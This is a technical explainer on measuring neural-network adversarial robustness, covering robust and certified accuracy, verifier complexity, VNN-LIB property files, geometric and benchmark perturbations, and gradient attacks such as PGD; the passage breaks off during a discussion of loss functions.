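# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of neural networks: what attacks, estimates and verifiers measure, and where they fail

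## What a robustness evaluation measures

The adversarial robustness of a neural network is its ability to keep giving the right output when an adversary makes the most damaging change to the input that stated limits allow. A robustness evaluation sets those limits, takes a trained network and a set of test inputs, and measures how many of the inputs the network still gets right, or how large a change it takes to make the network wrong. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong.

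The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, labelled "panda". For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labels the new picture "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reproduces the image. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, they used a larger shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

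GoogLeNet is outdated, but the question still takes the same form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a typical task in this yearly contest as one digit classifier, one image, a limit ε on how much the image may change, and a time limit.

### Margin, distance and accuracy

A classifier computes a score $f_j(x)$ for every class $j$ and outputs the class with the highest score. If the correct class of an input is $y$, its margin is

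$$g(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

and the network misclassifies $x$ when $g(x) < 0$. The perturbation set contains all the changed inputs that the evaluation allows. Most evaluations use an $\ell_p$ ball of radius ε around the original input $x_0$:

$$B_p(x_0, \varepsilon) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

The choice of $p$ fixes how to measure distance. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, so with two inputs the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square and the $\ell_2$ ball a disc. The altered panda lies in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.007. (Evaluators can also allow changes that no such ball describes, for instance rotations.)

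The minimal distortion $r^*$ is the distance from the original input to the nearest misclassified one:

$$r^* = \inf\{\|x - x_0\|_p : g(x) < 0\}.$$

For a test set of $N$ inputs $x_i$ with margins $g_i$, robust accuracy is the share on which the network is correct and stays correct under every allowed perturbation:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : g_i(x) \geq 0 \text{ for all } x \in B_p(x_i, \varepsilon)\}.$$

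Certified accuracy, $\mathrm{CA}(\varepsilon)$, counts only those inputs for which somebody has a proof of that condition, so it can never exceed robust accuracy. At ε = 0 robust accuracy is ordinary test accuracy, ties aside. For any larger ε it equals the share of inputs with $r^* \geq \varepsilon$, which means that a plot of robust accuracy against ε is a picture of how $r^*$ varies over the test set. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie. The survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), *SoK*, demands a strictly positive margin, which makes no difference except at ties.)

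Papers use "empirical robust accuracy" for different quantities, so readers need to check which one a paper means. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses it for the share of inputs on which a verifier has proved the model robust, which can underestimate the true robust accuracy. Many other papers use it for accuracy under attack, which can overestimate the true value.

### A network with a known answer

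Two inputs and two ReLUs are enough to try out these definitions. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the activation function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$: it passes positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. Take a network with the margin

$$g(x) = 1.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

the original input (0, 0), where the margin is 1.2, and the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is the square with corners (±ε, ±ε).

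The ReLU terms are convex functions of the input, so their sum is also convex. When one coordinate is fixed, a convex function has a maximum at one end of the other coordinate's range, so the sum reaches its maximum over the square at a corner. The margin subtracts this sum, so it reaches its minimum at the same corner.

| Corner | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, ε) | 2ε | 0 | 1.2 − 2ε |
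| (ε, −ε) | 0 | 2ε | 1.2 − 2ε |
| (−ε, ε) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| (−ε, −ε) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

The smallest margin is 1.2 − 2ε, which is negative when ε exceeds 0.6, so $r^* = 0.6$. At ε = 0.5 the smallest margin is 0.2, so the network is robust. At ε = 0.7 the point (0.7, 0.7) is a counterexample, an allowed input on which the property fails.

Checking corners works here because both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign. The one-input margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, has its minimum in the middle of the interval, so checking only the two ends would miss it.

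### Worst case and average case

Random testing estimates how much of the perturbation set a network classifies correctly, whereas worst-case robustness requires the network to classify every point in it correctly. In the two-input network at ε = 0.61, just past $r^*$, the misclassified points fill about 0.8% of the square, so the network is not robust at this radius. An evaluator who drew points uniformly would still expect to report an accuracy of about 99.2%, and would find no misclassified point in about 44% of runs of 100 draws.

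The gap between the effects of adversarial and random shifts grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear score, a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. An adversary who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and if the weights are all of size $m$, their typical effect is about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the adversary's shift is nearly 400 times as effective as a typical random one. Real networks are not linear, but experimental results are consistent with this explanation. After training with random noise of ±ε on each pixel, a digit classifier still got 86.2% of adversarial examples wrong, compared with 89.4% without the noise.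 Training on adversarial examples reduced this to 17.9%.

Tests with common corruptions such as fog, blur or compression artefacts are also average-case tests, since the evaluator applies a fixed list of corruptions and reports the mean accuracy. That mean may well be the more relevant number for a camera in bad weather, but it doesn't limit how far an adversary could reduce accuracy.

### Bounds from two sides

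A worst-case evaluation can either check whether the ball of a fixed radius ε contains a counterexample or determine how large $r^*$ is. In principle, solving either problem also solves the other. Knowing $r^*$ gives the yes-or-no answer for every ε, and a procedure that gives this answer for any ε can find $r^*$ by bisection. Ten answers narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001.

Most tools provide less than that. An attack searches for a counterexample, and if it finds one at distance $d$, then $r^* \leq d$. In the two-input network, an attack that finds (0.7, 0.1), where the margin is −0.2, shows that $r^* \leq 0.7$. Such a bound can be loose. For example, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step method behind the panda picture is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change. If an attack finds no counterexample, we can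 conclude nothing about $r^*$, because the attack may have missed one.

A proof that the ball of radius ρ contains no counterexample gives a lower bound, $r^* \geq \rho$. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both kinds of bound (the last inequality in their definition of the upper bound is printed the wrong way round) and propose a score, CLEVER, that is neither. If the margin cannot fall by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then $r^*$ is at least $g(x_0)/L$. CLEVER estimates $L$ by extrapolating from the gradients at sampled points. If that estimate is too low, the resulting radius is too large and may exceed $r^*$, so the score is not a lower bound. It is not an upper bound either, because it doesn't come with a counterexample.

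The gap between the certified lower bound and the upper bound from an attack depends considerably on how the network was trained. Salman, Yang and colleagues measured this gap on MNIST in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). For networks with ordinary training or training on adversarial examples, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound. For networks trained to have good certified bounds, the factor was below 1.5. They used only ten images, so the exact factors deserve little weight.

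Accuracy has the same bracket:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 92 of 100 test images correctly, an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those, and a verifier proves 35 others safe. The remaining 17 are undecided, so robust accuracy lies between 35% and 52%. A paper that reports only the 52% gives an upper bound that depends on how well one attack worked.

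### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for each input. It returns "verified" if it proves the property, "falsified" if it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if it does neither within the time limit. Anyone can check a falsified result by running the network on the counterexample, as the organisers of VNN-COMP do. A verified result cannot be checked by running the network on a single input, so it is only reliable if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

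A verifier is complete if it decides every instance when given enough time. With a five-minute limit, even a complete verifier can return unknown. Incomplete verifiers save time by computing a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball instead of computing that margin exactly. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, then, as Li and colleagues note, either the input is not robust or the bound is too loose to show that it is. An attack alone can return falsified or unknown, but never verified. Some methods are sound only with a certain probability, so a certificate may be wrong in, say, one case in a thousand.

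### Why exact answers are expensive

No known tool is fast, exact and applicable to every ReLU network, and there is strong reason to think that none can exist. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Searching for a counterexample in an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a problem of this form. NP-completeness means that a yes-answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. It also means that a method that quickly solved every instance would quickly solve every other problem whose yes-answers have such proofs, including many for which decades of research have found no fast method.

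The ReLUs make the question hard. Without them, the network computes an affine map and the question becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time (*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, 2026). Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input) or inactive (it outputs zero), so $k$ ReLUs have up to $2^k$ combinations of states.

To show hardness, Katz and his co-authors build a Boolean formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Inputs stand for variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is $1 - x$. A clause with the parts $q_1, q_2, q_3$ becomes

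$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 0 if all three parts are 0, and 1 if at least one part is 1; the ReLU stops the value from rising further when two or three parts are true. A last neuron adds up the $n$ clause values, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal $n$. An input of zeros and ones meets it exactly when it satisfies the formula.

Network inputs are real numbers, though, and fractions can cheat. The contradictory pair of clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" has no solution, yet at x = 0.5 both expressions equal 1. The 2017 paper adds an extra piece of network to rule fractions out, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this piece lets them through. Their replacement computes

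$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so that requiring a zero here forces a true-or-false value. (Katz and colleagues made a similar repair of their own in a later version.) Sälzer and Lange also mended the other half of the proof, which needs a short certificate for every yes-answer. The original used the input itself, without showing that its digits stay few enough. They use the list of which ReLUs are active, after which a linear program does the rest. The theorem stands, and they proved that it holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

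*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an even shorter encoding that looks much like the two-input network. The encoding gives each node $i$ of a graph an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)$ over all edges. By the corner argument, the maximum lies where every input is 0 or 1, and there the sum counts the edges between the two groups of nodes. Maximising it therefore means finding the largest cut of the graph, which is NP-hard. The number of corners to check grows from four with two inputs to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 300.

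Even approximating the minimal distortion is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the minimal $\ell_1$ distortion in a network of $n$ neurons. This is a worst-case result, so a fast verifier may still come close on many networks.

These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be far easier to verify. Katz and his co-authors tested their algorithm on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. They still proved several properties, because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. In general, a verifier has to consider both cases only for unstable neurons, which are ReLUs whose input can be positive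 or negative within the perturbation set, and there are often few of these when ε is small. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

Soltanalian's main result is that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network, even after small random noise is added to every weight. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. But an adversary still picks the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian expressly makes no claim about typical trained networks. Fast exact methods remain possible where few neurons are unstable, where training has produced wide margins, or where the number of inputs is fixed. For a fixed number of inputs, however, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network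 Verification* that the problem stays NP-hard if the network may be arbitrarily deep. If the depth is fixed as well, enumerating the network's linear pieces takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs, which makes the method too slow for images. None of these results can be used to predict how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network, so that has to be measured by running it.

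## Stating which perturbations are allowed

The ℓp ball is the most common way to state which perturbations are allowed because it is easy to write down, but few real perturbations have that shape. The table lists the main types of perturbation and the form each takes as input to a tool.

| Allowed change | What it models | What the tool receives |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | Small errors in every input, such as sensor noise or rounding | One interval per input, the usual form in VNN-COMP |
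| ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball | A limited total change, spread out or concentrated | One formula over all inputs; suits bound propagation and, for ℓ2, certificates based on added noise |
| A few pixels or a patch | Dirt, a sticker, a dead sensor cell | Intervals for the affected inputs, fixed values for the rest |
| Rotation, scaling, shear, lighting | A tilted, nearer or darker view | A few parameters and an extra first layer; DeepG, FGV, Super-DeepG |
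| Camera movement | A moving robot or vehicle | Pixel intervals computed from rendered images |
| Shifts from a generative model | Changes that have no simple formula | A region of the generator's inputs, with the generator placed before the classifier |
| Word substitutions | Typing errors and paraphrases | A list of sentences, or a box around their embeddings |
| Changed weights | Rounding to fewer bits, memory faults | Ranges for the weights; NNV |

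### Balls, patches and weights

The three balls differ in how an adversary can distribute the change. In the earlier example of a linear score, the ℓ∞ adversary shifts every input at once and can lower the score by ε times the sum of the $|w_i|$. An ℓ2 adversary can lower it only by ε times the Euclidean length of $w$, and an ℓ1 adversary only by ε times the largest $|w_i|$. Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable. If every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image shifts by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1, the ℓ2 distance is 2.8 and the ℓ1 distance is 78.4. The two-input network, however, has a minimal distortion of 0.6 in all three norms, because changing $x_1$ alone is the shortest way to a misclassified input.

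A patch at a known position is a box with zero width in every coordinate outside the patch. In the two-input network, if an adversary controls only $x_2$, the margin is $1.2 - |x_2|$ and the adversary must change $x_2$ by more than 1.2, twice the usual distance. If the position is unknown, the evaluator needs one box for each possible position. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels fits into a 224 by 224 image in 42,025 places, and there are about 2.4 trillion ways to pick five pixels from a digit image. The VNN-COMP benchmark VGGNET16, which Ladner and colleagues describe, avoids checking every choice by drawing the pixels at random, from one pixel to all 150,528. Proofs for such a draw don't cover an attacker who picks different pixels.

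Weights can change too, for example when engineers round them to fewer bits for a small device. Ladner and colleagues list weight perturbations among the features of the newest version of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University. The hard case is a simultaneous change to weights and inputs, because a verifier then has to bound products of two unknowns. Suppose that each of the four weights inside the ReLUs of the two-input network can move by up to δ. At the original input (0, 0) this has no effect, since the weights multiply zeros. Over the square of radius ε, however, the smallest margin drops from $1.2 - 2\varepsilon$ to

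$$1.2 - 2\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon\delta.$$

The network withstands every input change at ε = 0.5 and every weight change at (0, 0), but it fails under both together once δ exceeds 0.1. Testing input and weight changes separately would miss this failure.

### Writing the query

Verifiers read the network and the property from separate files. The network file is in ONNX, which stores the weights and a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. The property file is in VNN-LIB, a text format modelled on the language of general logic solvers. This separation lets engineers verify the same network file they deploy, as Roy, Antony and colleagues explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026).

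A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the evaluator has to negate the output condition. For the two-input network at ε = 0.5, the first step is to write a lower and an upper limit for each input. The property to prove is that the margin is at least zero, so its negation, a margin below zero, goes into the file. After a line with the version number, the file reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
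  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[0]  0.5))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[1]  0.5))
(assert (<  Y[0]  0.0))
```

The verifier looks for an input that satisfies all five assertions. In this format, "unsat" means the property is verified, and "sat", returned with the input, means it is falsified.

Small mistakes in such a file change the property being checked. At ε = 0.6 the smallest margin is exactly zero, so the property is true if the last line has `<` and false if it has `<=`. With ten classes, the negated condition must join the nine comparisons with "or", so that it holds when at least one wrong class reaches the score of the correct one. An evaluator who joins them with "and" asks for an input on which all nine wrong classes reach that score, and a proof that no such input exists is nearly worthless. The limits must also be in the units the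 network receives. If the software divides pixel values by 0.25 before they enter the network, a radius of 8/255 in the picture becomes 32/255 in the file.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and verifiers came to accept incompatible dialects. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, and did not specify whether numbers were real or floating-point. Evaluators worked around such restrictions by moving part of the property into the network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, for an aircraft taxiing controller, the output limit depends on the input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, where the property file can refer to them.

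Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues define formally and have checked for consistency in a proof assistant, makes several such detours unnecessary. A query now declares the type and shape of every input and output. It can include several networks, give a network several inputs (such as an image and its metadata), and constrain values in hidden layers. It can also declare two copies of one network, which lets an evaluator specify monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output). The evaluator can also use the two copies to specify global robustness, which requires similar outputs for *any* two inputs within ε of each other, instead of checking a ball around each test image. A query can also declare two networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a network before and after rounding. Both sets of weights are fixed, and a range of weights needs some other encoding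 because the format has no names for weights.

The type `real` in the example explicitly allows verifiers to treat numbers as exact. Many do, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors may invalidate the proofs. The meaning of the network file is also somewhat loose because ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing one for part of the format since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

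Adoption has been fast. Ladner and colleagues report that every regular-track benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 file, and that four extended-track benchmarks came only in that format.

### Rotation as an extra first layer

A rotation too slight for a person to notice can still change individual pixels by far more than an ℓp limit allows, as *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) points out. Raising the limit enough to include the rotated image would also allow strong arbitrary noise, which few networks withstand, so it makes more sense to limit the angle of rotation.

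Software fills each pixel of the rotated image by looking up where it came from. If the pixel lies at $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, then rotating backwards by the angle θ gives

$$u' = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta, \qquad v' = -u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta.$$

This point usually falls between the pixels of the original image $p$, so the software takes a weighted average of the nearest four, which is called bilinear interpolation:

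$$p_{u,v}(\theta) = \sum_{k,l} p_{k,l}\,\max(0, 1 - |u' - k|)\,\max(0, 1 - |v' - l|).$$

For a given photograph, the angle θ is the only unknown, so putting a layer that computes all these values in front of the classifier gives a combined network whose only input is θ. For a digit image, the query then needs two input limits instead of 1,568. Changes in contrast and brightness are even simpler because they turn a pixel value $p$ into $\alpha p + \beta$, which is linear in α and β. A linear layer with two inputs represents them exactly as long as no pixel leaves the valid range.

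Rotation is harder because each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes, and verifiers work best with boxes and straight lines. The simplest solution is to compute each pixel's lowest and highest values over the whole range of angles and give the verifier the resulting box. This box contains every rotated image, so a proof is sound. But it also contains images that no rotation produces, because it treats the pixels as independent.

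When a single white pixel on a black background moves sideways by $t$ pixel widths, with $t$ between 0 and 1, interpolation gives the old position brightness $1 - t$ and the new one $t$, so the two always add up to 1. A box that bounds each pixel separately allows any value from 0 to 1 for both. It therefore includes images that no shift produces, such as one with no dot and one with two full dots. A classifier that looks for exactly one dot is right on every shifted picture, but no verifier could prove this from the box.

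Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, keep the link between the pixels by bounding each one with two straight lines in the angle. Their tool DeepG finds the lower line for a pixel in three steps:

1. It samples some angles, computes the pixel value at each, and finds the line that lies as close as possible below these samples. In their example, for angles from 0 to π/4, this is $1.07 - 0.90\,\theta$.
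2. Between the samples the curve may dip below the line. DeepG bounds the largest dip by using a limit on how fast the pixel value can change. Here the bound is 0.08, with a numerical tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by both amounts, to $0.97 - 0.90\,\theta$, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

The upper line works the same way. In the sliding example the two lines coincide with the true values, and the impossible images disappear.

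Balunović and colleagues gave both encodings to the same verifier, DeepPoly, and tested them on MNIST digits that the network classified correctly. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepPoly proved 7.1% of the digits robust with intervals and 87.8% with lines. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions, it proved none robust with intervals and 77% with lines. An attack that tried 100 random rotations per digit found no misclassifications, and one that used random shifts succeeded on only 1% of digits. Random attacks are weak, but the low figures for intervals almost certainly reflect the encoding rather than a lack of robustness in the networks.

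Splitting the range of angles into narrow pieces and verifying each one separately also helps, since a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds DeepG for graphics processors as Super-DeepG, which users add as the first layer of a network in the verification library auto_LiRPA. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86 of 100 digits with pieces of 6 degrees. With pieces of 1 degree it certified 98, which is every digit the network classified correctly, and took 0.40 seconds per image. DeepG took 211 seconds, but it ran on an older processor without a graphics card, so better hardware explains part of the gap.

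FGV, the verifier that Yang, Laurel and colleagues presented in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), uses intervals, which are loose, but makes up for this with speed and extremely narrow pieces. It is fast enough to use during training, and on networks trained this way it certifies about as many images as Super-DeepG. On a network trained without it, FGV certified at most 23% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, however finely it split the angles, while Super-DeepG certified 65%. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel with several line segments instead of one. With pieces of 6 degrees, this method certified 91 digits, five more than Super-DeepG, but took about 25 times as long.

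All these proofs concern software that rotates a stored image using one particular interpolation rule. This calculation doesn't describe what happens when a camera tilts, because the camera records new scenery at the corners and samples the light again.

### Three benchmarks and what their proofs mean

Three VNN-COMP benchmarks use perturbations meant to be closer to changes in the physical world. The details below come from the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

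**MetaRoom** concerns robots that recognise indoor objects with a camera. Its proposers use a dense cloud of measured 3D points to compute the picture a camera would take from any position. They move this virtual camera slightly, along one axis or around another, and record the minimum and maximum of each of the 5,376 pixel values. The verifier must prove that a small convolutional network outputs the correct one of 20 labels for every image within these intervals.

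A successful proof means that the robot's classifier gives the right label from every camera position in the range, provided that the point cloud and the rendering match what the real camera sees. But the range is tiny. The description gives 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A robot moving at one metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds, and an evaluator would need 500 such ranges to cover one centimetre along one axis. The proof does not cover movement in several directions at once, changes in lighting or people walking past. Because the intervals treat the pixels as independent, it does cover some images that no camera position produces, including some with a little sensor noise. The amount of noise covered is a by-product of the encoding and was not chosen to match a real sensor.

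**dist_shift** uses a neural network to describe the perturbation. A generative model takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers called the latent code, and outputs a distorted version of the digit. The proposers trained it on shear, which slants the digit sideways. They joined the generator to an MNIST classifier, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier is right for every latent code in a ball around an average distortion of the digit. Of the joined network's 792 inputs, 784 are the digit's pixels, which are fixed, and eight are the latent code.

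This proof shows that the classifier is right on every picture the generator produces from that ball. But the generator may miss some of the slants that people write, and it may produce distortions that are not slants at all. For shear this weakness is avoidable, because shear has an exact formula and Super-DeepG verifies it directly. The approach is more useful for changes without a formula, such as rain on a windscreen, but for these it is also hardest to check whether the generator covers the real cases. An evaluator should at least measure how closely the generator can reproduce real examples that were not in its training data.

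**safeNLP** applies the same idea to text. Its two small classifiers decide, for instance, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human, a question European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. Text has no natural ε. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has about 60 million variants, and these don't include rephrasings. The proposers therefore altered each sentence in many ways, by changing letters, changing words, or having a language model rewrite the whole sentence. They converted each variant to 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a network that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors, and took the smallest box that contains all the variants. The verifier must prove that the classifier is right everywhere in the box.

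A proof covers all the variants used to draw the box and any other sentence whose vector falls inside it, but it misses paraphrases whose vectors fall outside, and there may be many of these. Suppose the box comes from 100 variants and the 30 coordinates vary independently. A new variant made in the same way stays within the limits of any one coordinate with probability 99/101, but within all 30 only about 55% of the time. Real coordinates are not quite independent, so the true figure will differ, but it is easy to measure with fresh paraphrases. The box may also contain the vector of a sentence with a different meaning, in which case the proof guarantees a wrong answer for that sentence. Sentence-BERT itself is not verified, because verifying whole language models is much harder, so the proof relies on Sentence-BERT to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

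In all three cases, the verified statement is about a set of numbers. The claim that those numbers correspond to camera positions, handwriting or meaning depends on ordinary testing, and is often the weakest part of the argument.

### Choosing ε

The size of the perturbation set strongly affects the result. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, trained to be easy to certify, reach a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255 and 35.5% at 8/255. Accuracy without perturbation also falls, from 83.5% to 57.2%, presumably because training for the larger radius lowers it more.

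Many published radii come from convention or from what the tools can handle. A VNN-COMP benchmark on power grids, for instance, adjusted the perturbation size according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This yields problems of medium difficulty, which are good for comparing verifiers, but it doesn't show how much electricity demand varies. For an application, the radius should come from a measurement. If repeated photographs of a still scene differ by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, a certificate needs ε of at least 3/255 to cover that noise. MetaRoom gives an example of a correct proof that covers only perturbations too small to matter.

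A radius can also be too large. On a scale from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey image is within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of every possible picture. The network gives this image some label, so at ε = 0.5 it cannot be robust on pictures of any other class. With ten equally common classes, no network can then have a robust accuracy above 10%, ties aside. More generally, if two images of different classes are at distance $d$, their midpoint lies within $d/2$ of both, and no network can be robust on both at a radius larger than $d/2$. Half the smallest such distance in a data set is a quick upper limit for ε.

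Staying below this limit isn't enough, because the correct label may change inside the ball even if no test image lies there to show it. Suppose that in the two-input example the correct label changes once $x_1$ exceeds 0.4. The proof at ε = 0.5 is still valid, but it now guarantees that the network is wrong at (0.45, 0). An input whose true class changes while the network's output stays the same is called an invariance-based adversarial example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, constructed such inputs for image classifiers with certified robustness. The changes were within the range the certificates covered, yet human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class. The researchers also found that training against ordinary adversarial examples makes networks more prone to this error.

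No verifier can detect that a set includes inputs whose correct label has changed, because the property file assigns one label to the whole set, so people have to check. An evaluator can make images at the edge of the set, using the changes most likely to alter the class, and ask people to label them without seeing the originals. If their labels often differ from the original ones, the set is too large. The same check applies to rotation angles, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and to boxes around sentence vectors, where the evaluator can look for sentences with a different meaning whose vectors fall inside.

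## Searching for counterexamples with attacks

An attack can miss counterexamples that exist, so accuracy measured with a weak search can overstate a network's robustness. Researchers have repeatedly published figures that a better search later cut by tens of percentage points.

Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which a quantity changes as each input coordinate increases. Computing it requires access to the network's weights, so these are white-box attacks. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs.

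### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the one-step method behind the panda picture with smaller steps. The evaluator first chooses a loss $L$, a function that grows as the network gets closer to a mistake. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ε and a step size η, each step computes

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}))\big).$$

1. The attack starts at the original input or at a random point in the ball.
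2. It computes the gradient of the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. It moves every coordinate by η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. The projection $P$ moves any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keeps pixels within their valid range.
5. If the network misclassifies the new point, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it returns to step 2 until it has used up its steps.

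When the attack takes a single step of size ε from the original input, it is the fast gradient sign method. For an $\ell_2$ ball, the attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

PGD only climbs towards a nearby maximum of the loss, so evaluators usually run it from several random starts. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Madry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard attack, found that runs from many random starts ended at similar maxima. They argued from this that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only first derivatives. That may hold for the networks they trained, but it isn't true in general, as an example with two inputs shows.

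### The two-input network at ε = 0.7

The margin of this network is $1.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and at ε = 0.7 the square around (0, 0) contains counterexamples. Suppose an attack uses the negative margin as its loss and a step size of 0.2, and starts at the random point (0.1, −0.3). Only the second ReLU is active there, so the loss rises when $x_1$ increases and $x_2$ decreases.

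| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.7) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.7, −0.7) | −0.2 |

The third step would have moved $x_2$ to −0.9, but the projection put it back at −0.7. The attack found a counterexample with the lowest margin in the square.

The same attack fails when it starts from the original input (0, 0). Both ReLUs receive exactly zero there, the point where a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. Common software sets the slope to 0 at this point, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves, no matter how many steps it runs.

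PGD also stalls from a random start in the left quarter of the square, where $x_1 < -|x_2|$. Both ReLUs are off there, so the margin is 1.2 everywhere in that region. Any other start leads to a margin of −0.2, so one random start fails with probability 1/4, and five all fail with probability $(1/4)^5$, about 0.001. The gradient still helps a lot. A uniformly drawn point is a counterexample only about 7.7% of the time, but PGD started from such a point finds one 75% of the time.

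An evaluator who ran PGD only from (0, 0) would get the same result at ε = 0.7 as at ε = 0.5, where the network really is robust. More steps wouldn't reveal the difference, but restarts would. In a large network the flat regions can fill almost the whole ball, and then restarts don't help much either. (People who test verifiers exploit this weakness by planting counterexamples that PGD is likely to miss.)

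### The choice of loss and step size

The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla f_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla f_j.$$

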